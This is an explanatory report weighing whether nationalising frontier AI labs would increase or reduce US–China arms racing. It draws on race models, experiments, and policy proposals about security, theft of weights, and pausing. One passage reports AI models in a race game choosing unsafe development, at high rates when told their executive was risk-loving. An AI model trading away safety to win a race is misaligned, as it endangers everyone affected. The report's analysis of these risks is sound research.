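# Would nationalising AI research increase or decrease arms racing between states?

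## What nationalisation and arms racing mean, and the two opposed answers

Nationalising AI research means a government taking ownership or decisive control of the organisations that develop the most capable AI. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether this would increase or decrease arms racing between states, above all between the United States and China. Supporters expect a takeover to end rivalry among companies inside one country, leaving the remaining developer with less reason to hurry. Critics expect it to turn a commercial contest into one between governments, which have armed forces and larger budgets.

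Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual work. Private companies lead the work towards both. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that explicitly aim to exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks.

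### The ladder of state control

The word "nationalisation" suggests a government buying or seizing a company. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 Cairo Review analysis, treats seizure as the far end of a continuum that a government would probably move along in stages.

The lowest rung is visibility. Companies report their large computing clusters, safety incidents and model evaluation results, and they meet security standards. The next rung is permission, which gives officials a say before a company releases a model or opens risky biological or hacking capabilities to the public. The United States has a voluntary form of pre-release review under Executive Order 14409, which *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) criticised as unclear. Under integration, companies run classified development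 work, depend on defence and intelligence contracts, and receive priority access to chips and power. The top rung is ownership, which the Cairo Review expects governments to choose only after a crisis or after the lower rungs have failed.

Gradual increases in government control that stop short of ownership are usually called "soft nationalisation", after Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024). Cheng and Katzke expected Washington to combine many measures, such as permanent government liaisons inside the companies, seats on their boards, and licences for large training runs. They thought outright ownership was unlikely because the industry had drawn more than $1 trillion in private funding, the leading laboratories were closely tied to the rest of some of the world's largest corporations, and American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's technological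 lead.

Ownership is also a poor guide to control. The Cairo Review emphasises custody of the models, authority over their release, and the final say over their use. A government could own a laboratory but let its managers pursue customers, and a private company could in practice do whatever a defence ministry asks. The useful questions about arms racing are therefore who holds the models, who decides on their release, and who sets the aims. Custody affects how easily a rival can steal the work and close the gap. Control over release affects how much commercial pressure speeds it up, and how much a foreign government can learn from the published product. The aims determine what the developer counts as winning. A state programme, meaning a single AI development effort that a government owns or directs, puts all these powers in the same hands.

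### What counts as more racing

In an arms race, rival states build up a military or strategic capability in response to each other. The term "AI race" is broader. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *AI race* defines it as a competition between rival teams to develop advanced AI first, and uses "AI arms race" only for a contest over military superiority. So companies can be in an AI race without their governments being in an arms race.

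The entry also explains why competition is dangerous even when nobody intends harm. If the first team to succeed takes most of the benefits, each team has a strong reason to improve its chances, and relaxing safety precautions is one way to do that. Racing here means developing AI faster or less carefully than one would if no rival might get there first. The entry adds that a race between governments in particular could increase global instability and make war between great powers more likely.

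"More racing" can therefore mean faster development, less care by each developer, or a higher chance of conflict. Each leaves different traces.

| Meaning | What an observer could measure | Why the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faster development | Spending, computing capacity, months between successive models | Companies also spend heavily for ordinary commercial reasons |
| Less care per developer | Shortened testing, safety thresholds loosened after a rival's advance | A secret programme publishes no testing dates |
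| Higher chance of conflict | Secrecy, military adoption, sabotage, threats against data centres | Armed forces adopt useful technology in calm periods too |

Timing helps to distinguish an arms race from enthusiasm for AI. A sharp rise in China's AI budget soon after a US announcement is better evidence of a race than two large budgets that grew independently.

Nationalisation can also reduce arms racing in one sense while increasing it in others. Suppose the United States merged its laboratories and gained a year's lead over China. The merged programme might test each model for longer than any company does today, while China, alarmed by the merger, doubled its spending and began to plan sabotage. The United States would then be developing AI more carefully, but China would be developing it faster, and the risk of conflict between them would be higher.

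### Why people propose a state programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the idea in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast, and said it need not be literal nationalisation. The companies might have the same kind of relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or enter a joint venture with it. This would be deep integration on the ladder, though the state would gain most of the powers of an owner.

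Aschenbrenner's first reason was security, which he thought was nearly sufficient on its own. A trained model consists of numerical parameters called weights, so anyone who copies them has the model. He doubted that any private company could protect its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence effort without state vetting, monitoring and physical protection. He also thought it reckless to let a chief executive command a military power comparable to a nuclear arsenal, when courts, constitutions and professional norms already restrain governments.

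Aschenbrenner's safety argument bears most directly on racing. He argued that competing laboratories might all rush through the most dangerous period because any that stopped alone would fall behind. A single project could "spend some of our lead" over foreign rivals on solving safety problems before it trained the next system. But he also wanted the project as a way to win the race against authoritarian powers, and these aims conflict. He illustrated the conflict with a scenario in which officials see warning signs and consider delaying a training run by three months, then receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is pressing ahead. He did not say what they should do. To reduce the rivalry, he proposed offering other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them, if they gave up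 their own superintelligence projects.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach looks back at these predictions and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The takeover and the international bargain are both political predictions, which is a reason to treat them with caution.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) puts the security case more bluntly, calling it almost certain that the Chinese Communist Party has penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, a lead over China may be worth little, because each advance soon leaks. But the state could respond by protecting private companies, so the argument supports integration more readily than ownership. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* gives a less public-spirited reason for state involvement, which is that governments will want to control AGI once they see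 it as a route to power, as they did with nuclear weapons. Some of the people who would lose control do not reject the idea. Cassel, in *Sam Altman wonders*, quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he may not think it likely.

The proposal reached Congress on 19 November 2024 as the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report called for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All twelve members of the commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, voted for the report.

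The commission proposed more modest means than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. The original project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a government programme under military command. The commission asked for multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for funding to support it, but gave no figure. It also asked the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. The companies' ownership would not have changed. But the plan did make racing the programme's stated purpose. The report's introduction lists AI beside chips, aviation, batteries and robotics among the sectors in which China seeks self-sufficiency and global dominance. That describes an ambitious industrial policy, but not a Chinese race to AGI.

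Axios (2025), covering the recommendation, described a Washington that wanted to outcompete China but had little interest in regulating AI. The Manhattan Project comparison nevertheless caught on. By March 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that in the same month the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that such a government-backed push could backfire. They preferred deterrence, transparency and international cooperation.

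### The Effective Altruism Forum exchange

*Should we nationalize AI development?*, a short Effective Altruism Forum discussion from before 2025, states the two answers most directly. The questioner, who professed to know little about the topic, proposed that the United States ban private companies from building AGI, encourage other countries to do the same, and hire the displaced researchers into one autonomous agency. The questioner argued that companies put capabilities ahead of safety because AGI is a winner-takes-all prize and they fear losing it. On this view, a merger would pool their abilities and remove competitors, so the agency would have less fear of being overtaken and could give a larger share of its time to safety. The resulting AI would also be more likely to serve someone who cares about the general public.

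Ryan Carey replied that the idea was not new. Warner had wondered aloud whether it might serve national security to merge OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and perhaps Amazon, since the country had had one Manhattan Project and not three. Carey accepted the advantages and set three disadvantages against them:

- Nationalisation could increase investment, since the federal government spends about $6 trillion a year against Alphabet's $0.2 trillion, and this could feed racing between nations.
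- Racing between nations could be more hostile than racing between companies, perhaps to the point of violence.
- The government cared much less about existential risk from AI than the leading companies did, and knew much less about it.

Carey judged that most people worried about existential risk would not want nationalisation at that time, but that each objection could weaken. Google's research budget might grow, Chinese growth and AI progress might change the international situation, and more specialists in existential risk might enter government.

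The questioner then asked why nationalisation would increase racing between nations by more than it reduced racing between companies. Their intuition was the opposite, especially if the government took a cosmopolitan tone by describing the work as a project for all humanity, inviting talented people from every nation, and publicly committing to some uses of AGI and against others. Carey answered that the loudest American message on AI was about staying ahead of China, whereas the companies at least talked about public benefit. Asked how violence might start, Carey pointed to covert sabotage between rival programmes.

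Neither side put numbers on the comparison, and Carey's opening list said only that nationalisation could increase international racing, not that the increase would outweigh the decrease at home. The budget figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because most federal spending goes to pensions, health care, defence and interest. The relevant figure is how much new money a state programme would add to what the companies already invest. The questioner's argument also has a gap, because a merger in the United States removes American competitors but leaves the Chinese ones in place. If China also followed the advice to nationalise, two consolidated programmes would compete, and whether either country could slow down would depend on how far ahead one was and what each expected the other to do if it won.

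Carey's contrast between national and corporate rhetoric is also somewhat weaker than it was. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) traces how the laboratories and their investors moved over about two years from promising benefits for all humanity to describing AI as a zero-sum game. Private ownership therefore doesn't guarantee peaceful rhetoric, though government control may still make the rhetoric more hostile. An essay in Lawfare warns that if many countries seek complete domestic control over the essential inputs to AI, they raise the odds of an all-out arms race in which national security determines what they build.

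### Compared with what?

The answer depends on what a state programme is compared with. Barnett and Scher compare a US National Project with a "Light-Touch" world, in which companies develop AI under limited regulation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both, but the risk of war as high under the national project and medium under light-touch development. They list "arms race" among the national project's drawbacks and "corporate racing" among those of light-touch development. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as low under the national project, because it limits the spread of dangerous models, and high under light-touch development.

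These ratings are the two researchers' judgements of a national project that races for unilateral American control over global AI development. Part of the risk of war therefore comes from the aim they assign to the project. A government that took over the same laboratories to slow AI development would need a separate rating.

Private competition also varies with regulation. Companies under almost no rules may cut their testing whenever a competitor gains ground. Companies that must all pass the same tests before release have less to gain from testing less, and their government can improve their security without merging them. If regulation can deliver a given benefit, that benefit is not a reason for more state control. A state programme should be compared with both unregulated and regulated private competition, because it may reduce racing relative to the first but increase it relative to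 the second.

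## Fewer developers at home and a longer lead abroad

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Merging the American companies under state control would largely end the race among them. The effect on the race with China depends on how many developers compete, how far ahead the leader is, and how much each competitor fears another's success. A mathematical model from 2013 relates these three factors.

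### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a single number for its skill and resources, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum μ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

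The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Enmity also equals the largest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win, if the alternative were a rival winning with no risk. So a team with e = 0.5 is already very hostile, since it would accept a risk of catastrophe as high as 50% to stop a rival from winning safely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was lagging behind a rival. Accepting a 10% risk requires an enmity of only 0.1. The Cold War slogan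 "Better dead than Red", which the three men offer as a parallel, would require an enmity of at least 1 if taken literally.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. The leader's choice of safety then follows in four steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It has to make up its whole deficit by cutting precautions.
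2. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster.
3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s.
4. The second team therefore undercuts the leader only if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader sets its safety level s to its lead divided by enmity, Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With more precautions it would lose the race to a less careful team, and with fewer it would run extra risk for no benefit. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would raise safety to 0.8, and so would halving enmity to 0.25. If a merger doubled both the lead and enmity, safety would stay at 0.4.

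The number of teams matters because a crowded field tends to have a close second. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), so it is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Averaging over all possible gaps, with capabilities between 0 and 1, gives an expected risk of disaster of

1 − [1 − (1 − e)^(n+1)] / [e(n + 1)].

The formula gives these risks:

| Enmity | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
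|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

These figures are not forecasts, and comparing them with one another is more informative than looking at their absolute size. They assume that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, so that cutting corners helps a team relatively little, the risk at e = 0.5 falls to 0.27 with five teams and 0.12 with two.

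### What a merger does in the model

Suppose four American companies and one Chinese developer are racing, and the United States merges its four into one. The risk of disaster falls from 0.67 to 0.42 if enmity stays at 0.5, but returns to about 0.67 if state ownership raises enmity to 1.

A smaller increase in enmity is enough to cancel the benefit in other cases. With only three teams at the start, enmity would have to rise from 0.5 to just 0.69. With five teams and a low starting enmity of 0.2, a rise to about 0.45 would be enough. So the case for merging is weakest where the companies are few and not very hostile to one another, because there is less domestic pressure to remove. A government may have stronger reasons than a company to fear a foreign rival's success, since it has to consider military security as well as market share.

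The risk also depends on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 0.56, compared with 0.42 when everything is public. Even the most capable team possible then chooses a safety level of only 0.67, because it can't tell whether it is far enough ahead to be more careful. Companies reveal a good deal about their capabilities by selling products, and a state programme might reveal much less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy in any case. A merger that turned five visible competitors into two secret ones would cut the risk from 0.67 to 0.56, less than half the reduction if the two remained visible.

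Secrecy can also make the race safer in this model. When enmity is at its maximum and capability matters more than risk-taking, the race is safer if teams cannot see one another's progress, because the leader no longer cuts precautions for fear of a close rival. It is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, though a government that had just taken over its country's best laboratories would hardly be in that position.

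### What the model leaves out

In the model, a merged team gets a single random draw of capability, as if three of the four companies had closed. If it instead kept the highest capability among the four, the risk at e = 0.5 would be 0.38 instead of 0.42. Combining the companies' chips and staff might lower the risk further, unless the takeover drove the staff away.

The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity, which obscures which rival limits the leader's safety. The leader must keep its safety level below Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, for each rival. Suppose an American company is 0.1 ahead of an American competitor with an enmity of 0.2, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese developer with an enmity of 0.9. The domestic competitor limits the leader's safety to 0.5, but the Chinese developer limits it to 0.33, so absorbing the domestic competitor makes no difference. If the domestic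 competitor's enmity were 0.5, it would limit the leader's safety to 0.2, and a merger would raise that limit to 0.33. Merging American companies therefore makes the leader more careful only if a domestic competitor currently sets the lowest limit.

The teams also differ from states. They have no armies or spies, cannot sign treaties, and cannot respond to a merger by spending more, because their capabilities are fixed before the game begins. The model therefore covers racing only in the sense of taking less care, and does not address faster development or the chance of war.

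The model also assumes that one developer wins for good. Lawfare criticises the race metaphor for implying such a finish line. If AI keeps improving and no developer ever wins for good, coming second is less disastrous and enmity should be lower.

Policy can lower enmity directly without reducing the number of teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the same model, under which the winning firm gives part of its profits to good causes, so each team has less to fear from losing. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 each pledge half the prize to causes whose funding they regard as 20% as bad as a disaster. If each believes the other would pay, their effective enmity falls to 0.56 and the risk of disaster falls from 0.67 to 0.45. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings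 and break its pledge. This would be a bigger problem between governments, because no common court could compel them to pay.

### Experiments with race games

Real decision-makers may not calculate perfectly, as the teams in the model do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a related game. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

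In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

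The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than those in the other groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

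In exploratory analyses, players copied each other. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, also exploratory, is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. That result was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis ignored players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

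Copying matters for nationalisation because one careless programme can make another careless, and restraint may spread the same way. But every game had two players, so the experiment can't show whether removing competitors would help. The setback also hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster ruins everyone, so even the losing team has a reason to want the winner to be careful.

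*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), an extension published in August 2026, did vary the number of companies, but with AI models as players. It included 180 races among three, four or five copies of the same model, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16.2% of decisions with three companies, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano the figures were 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of competitors. Adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the results don't isolate the effect of the number of companies. The researchers ran no matching two-company races.

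Instructions had a much larger effect than the number of rivals. When Pham and colleagues told models that their company had a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This doesn't show that a developer's mandate matters more than its number of competitors, because a model that follows an instruction about its character is not weighing up a strategic situation, and the models may not have understood theirs. In a separate check, another model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The claim that fewer competitors means more caution still rests on theory.

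### How much domestic rivalry a merger would remove

The fullest analysis of how a merger would affect racing is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They agree that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete for computing power and credit, and the government could restrain separate companies through regulation instead.

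Competition can also improve safety. Companies have an incentive to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If customers can tell which products are safer, companies can compete on safety. A merger would remove these incentives along with the harmful ones. Davidson and Hadshar do not know which incentives are stronger, so they treat the benefit at home as real but of uncertain size.

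The number of developers may also fall without a takeover, because each generation of models costs more to train. Davidson and Hadshar expect rising costs to leave fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If the revenue from AGI were more than twice the cost of developing it, a second developer could enter, split the market and still make money. Antitrust law also makes a private monopoly difficult, but a government could override it. A complete merger is therefore one of the few changes that state control could bring about and commercial pressure probably would not.

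Governments could instead coordinate the companies and leave them separate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes bringing together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on shared safety protocols. The plan would also use the companies' expertise to build highly secure government-owned data centres. It therefore involves the state a good deal, but its effect on domestic racing does not depend on who owns the companies.

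### How a merger could lengthen the lead

A merger might also make the United States more careful by putting it further ahead of China. Davidson and Hadshar think the size of the American lead is the main influence on how hard the United States has to race. By their reasoning, faster American development could, paradoxically, lead to less racing. Like Aschenbrenner, they think a country could use a long lead for safety work, and they place the critical period for this between human-level AI and superintelligence. In the race model, too, the leader's safety rises with Δ.

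The extra lead would come mainly from pooling computing power. If four companies with equal amounts pooled theirs, they could train a model with four times as much computation as any of them could alone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites forecasts that by 2030 developers will be able to use 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. That is slightly less than fourfold growth a year. On these assumptions, pooling would give the United States about one extra year of growth in computing power.

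The gain would happen only once and would probably be smaller in practice. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and chips in scattered data centres are harder to combine in one training run. China could also pool its resources. By the same calculation, merging two equal developers would gain it about six months, which would halve the American benefit, and merging four would leave the gap unchanged.

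A year's lead in computing power may not give a country a year's lead in anything else. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities an AI lead consists of, how large it would have to be and how long it would have to last. He points out that manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances also affect how much power a country gets from its models. A country that had slightly worse models but put them to use faster might not be behind in any way its government cared about. The lead that matters for safety is how long the United States could stop developing more capable models without losing whatever its leaders think they are racing for.

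### A longer lead that nobody spends

In the race model, the leader always uses as much of its lead as it can to improve safety, because it wants to avoid a disaster and gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A state programme might behave differently. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that if the government justified the merger by the need to beat China, it could find pausing at the critical moment politically harder than separate companies would have, even with a longer lead. Officials who had told Congress that the country was in a race would have to explain why they were stopping while ahead.

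Hastings-Woodhouse expects an American state project to aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, and considers this a legitimate priority. But the report urges the project's leaders to keep the option of giving up that goal if evidence shows they cannot reach it safely. Its proposals would make a pause depend less on political courage. The project would define in advance the risk levels at which work must stop, and could not move to the next stage of development without positive evidence of safety. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse a training run.

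These rules could help a great deal if they stayed in force. But the government that wrote them could also suspend them, and would be most tempted to when a rival seemed to be catching up. A private company can be ordered to stop by an outside regulator that does not share its interest in finishing first. A state that owns the developer has to build that independent check into its own programme.

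### Theft of model weights

Theft could erase a longer lead. Aschenbrenner thinks companies may need government help to prevent it, and a RAND Corporation report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites supports this view. A single project should be easier to defend in some respects, because it would have fewer separate security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and probably access to the government's best security.

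A state project would also be a more attractive target. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to provoke more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defences were ready. Its size could be a weakness too, because every additional building and employee gives an intruder another way in. They conclude that the weights would be harder to steal but China would put more effort into stealing them, and they do not know which effect would be larger.

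Whether a merger lengthens the American lead can depend on how it changes the risk of theft. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead, and a successful theft would cut this to two months. With a 50% chance of theft, the expected lead is seven months. Now suppose a merger extends the lead to 18 months, and theft would still cut it to two. If better security reduces the chance of theft to 20%, the expected lead is nearly 15 months. If more determined attacks raise the chance to 70%, the expected lead is slightly less than seven months, so the merger has gained nothing.

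Strong defences against theft could shut out criminals and weaker states altogether, but China has the resources and the strongest motive to keep trying. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think a merger is more likely to slow the global spread of dangerous models than to protect the American lead over China.

The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes a forecasting exercise whose participants favoured protecting separate companies over merging them. They doubted that the government could directly manage AI development on the Cold War model, because talent is specialised and dispersed and private companies are firmly in the lead. But they found serious weaknesses in the companies' defences against espionage, and saw a role for the government as the companies' security partner.

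### The tentative verdict

Davidson and Hadshar call the overall effect of centralising Western AGI development very unclear. Their best guess is that racing between the United States and China would intensify, because China would speed up its own development and try harder to steal American models. China might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. They see little domestic benefit to offset this, because they think regulation could control much of the racing among Western companies. They think centralisation is probably bad, but mainly because it would concentrate power in a single project closely tied to the government.

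They also describe what would change their minds about racing. China might have too little access to chips to respond effectively, or the American merger might be surprisingly efficient. In either case the United States would gain a longer lead and could race less. Regulation of separate companies might also be so weak that a merger was the only practical way to stop them from racing. The verdict therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how China would respond, which the note supports with reasoning but no historical or experimental evidence.

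### Would a state programme be slower?

All of this assumes that a merger would not slow the United States down. Many critics of nationalisation expect that it would, including the economist Tyler Cowen, who made the case in a column for The Free Press in March 2026. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen accepts that the Manhattan Project succeeded under central control but argues that AI is different. Private companies built the strongest models, even in China, where the state plays a much larger role in the economy. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, and governments have a poor record of scaling up advanced software projects. He thinks replacing the companies with bureaucratic procurement would destroy them and give the lead to America's competitors.

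The argument about salaries is strong against a government laboratory that pays civil-service wages. It is weaker against the arrangement Aschenbrenner had in mind, in which companies work for the Pentagon as contractors and could still set their own salaries. The success of private developers also shows that private development works, but not what would happen to an organisation that the state took over after it had already assembled its staff, chips and methods.

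In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues more broadly that markets are a process of discovery in which companies try different ideas and find out which ones work. Under state ownership, he says, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He also objects to "soft" forms of nationalisation, such as government equity stakes. The AI Now Institute, a strong critic of the AI industry whose politics differ from Thierer's, similarly warns that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a nation competitive.

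How much this matters depends on what drives AI progress at the time. If progress comes mainly from larger training runs, a single project loses little by following one plan and gains from pooling chips. If it comes from unexpected ideas, a single project that backs the wrong approach has no domestic competitor to show it the mistake.

Lost revenue could also slow a state programme. Writing about government delays to model releases, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that developers recover a significant part of a model's training costs in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison 2026). He adds that investors in data centres are counting on customers all over the world. A programme that kept its best models secret would give up much of this income, and Congress would have to replace it. It could afford to, but the programme's pace would then depend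 on Congress's yearly budget decisions.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue the opposite in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They point to the US's long history of fostering technology for the public good, from space to telecommunications. Their main concern is whose values the models serve, and they propose a takeover if investors abandon the companies. The alternative would then be a company short of money, and a state programme might well be faster.

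### Whether a slower leader calms its rival

If Cowen and Thierer are right that nationalisation would hold back the leading country, the race model implies that it would increase racing, because a badly run merger reduces the leader's capability and so shrinks its lead. With enmity at 0.5, a fall in the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2, because the second team can then win by cutting fewer precautions. Slowing down to take precautions has a different effect, because the leader is then using its lead to improve safety, which is what made the lead valuable.

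Some inefficiency would be harmless if the lead were large enough, because the leader can take full precautions when its lead exceeds the rival's enmity. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.3, it could lose up to 0.2 of its lead and remain completely safe. The same loss would be dangerous if the takeover had also raised enmity to 0.5.

Outside the model, a rival's reaction would depend on what it wanted. If the Chinese government mainly feared American domination, a shorter American lead would give it less reason for emergency spending. If it hoped to win, it would see a struggling American programme as an opportunity, because extra spending would be more likely to succeed. The closing passage of Cowen's own column, which he reproduces in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), gives a reason to take the fear of domination seriously. He writes that the biggest risk is that the government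 with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and that the United States might behave worse the less constrained it is.

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players responded more consistently to their opponent's last move than to who was ahead, which suggests that a leader's conduct could matter more than the size of its lead. On that evidence, an American programme that slowed down to test its models would do more to calm China than one that slowed down because its researchers had resigned. But the players could see each other's every move. China could respond to American caution only if it could observe it, and a secret programme would make that difficult.

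## What a government wants compared with what a company wants

Nationalisation would move decisions about the goals of AI development from company managers, who answer to investors and customers, to officials, who answer to political leaders who have to think about foreign armies and the next election. Companies and governments both have reasons to hurry, so the effect on racing depends on how badly each wants to win, how much each would lose in a catastrophe, and how likely each thinks a catastrophe is.

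### Profit and power

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of AI companies in an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and calls this a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning that race in September 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, but says the company has tried to put "prudence over profit".

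A company can survive coming second by selling a slightly worse model at a lower price. Its engineers can move to the winner, and its investors can own shares in several developers. Managers seeking profit also have a reason to stop speeding up once extra speed costs more than customers will pay for it. These limits are weaker for governments. A country cannot buy a share in its rival's security, and leaders who believe national survival is at stake may not ask whether the spending will pay for itself.

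Governments also care about relative power. Suppose AI doubled American output and tripled Chinese output. Americans would be much richer, but a defence planner in Washington would see that China's economy had grown by half relative to America's. Prestige is also relative, because only one country can be first.

Governments also have motives that have less to do with rivalry. The US government has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Agencies want budgets and staff, so an agency that ran a state programme would want it to continue, and a foreign threat would be a good argument for that.

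Elections could make a government more or less inclined to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American ruling party may neglect the country's long-term interest because it faces a presidential election every four years. But voters may want caution. The paper cites polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Poll answers are also a weak guide to how people would vote after a president announced that China was ahead.

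### Who bears the cost of a catastrophe

The owners of a company cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose an AI accident does $10 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $1 trillion. Its shareholders lose at most $1 trillion, and other people bear the rest. A government whose citizens suffered most of that damage would have to pay for hospitals and repairs, would collect less tax, and might lose office. On this reasoning, a state should take fewer risks than a company and be more willing to delay.

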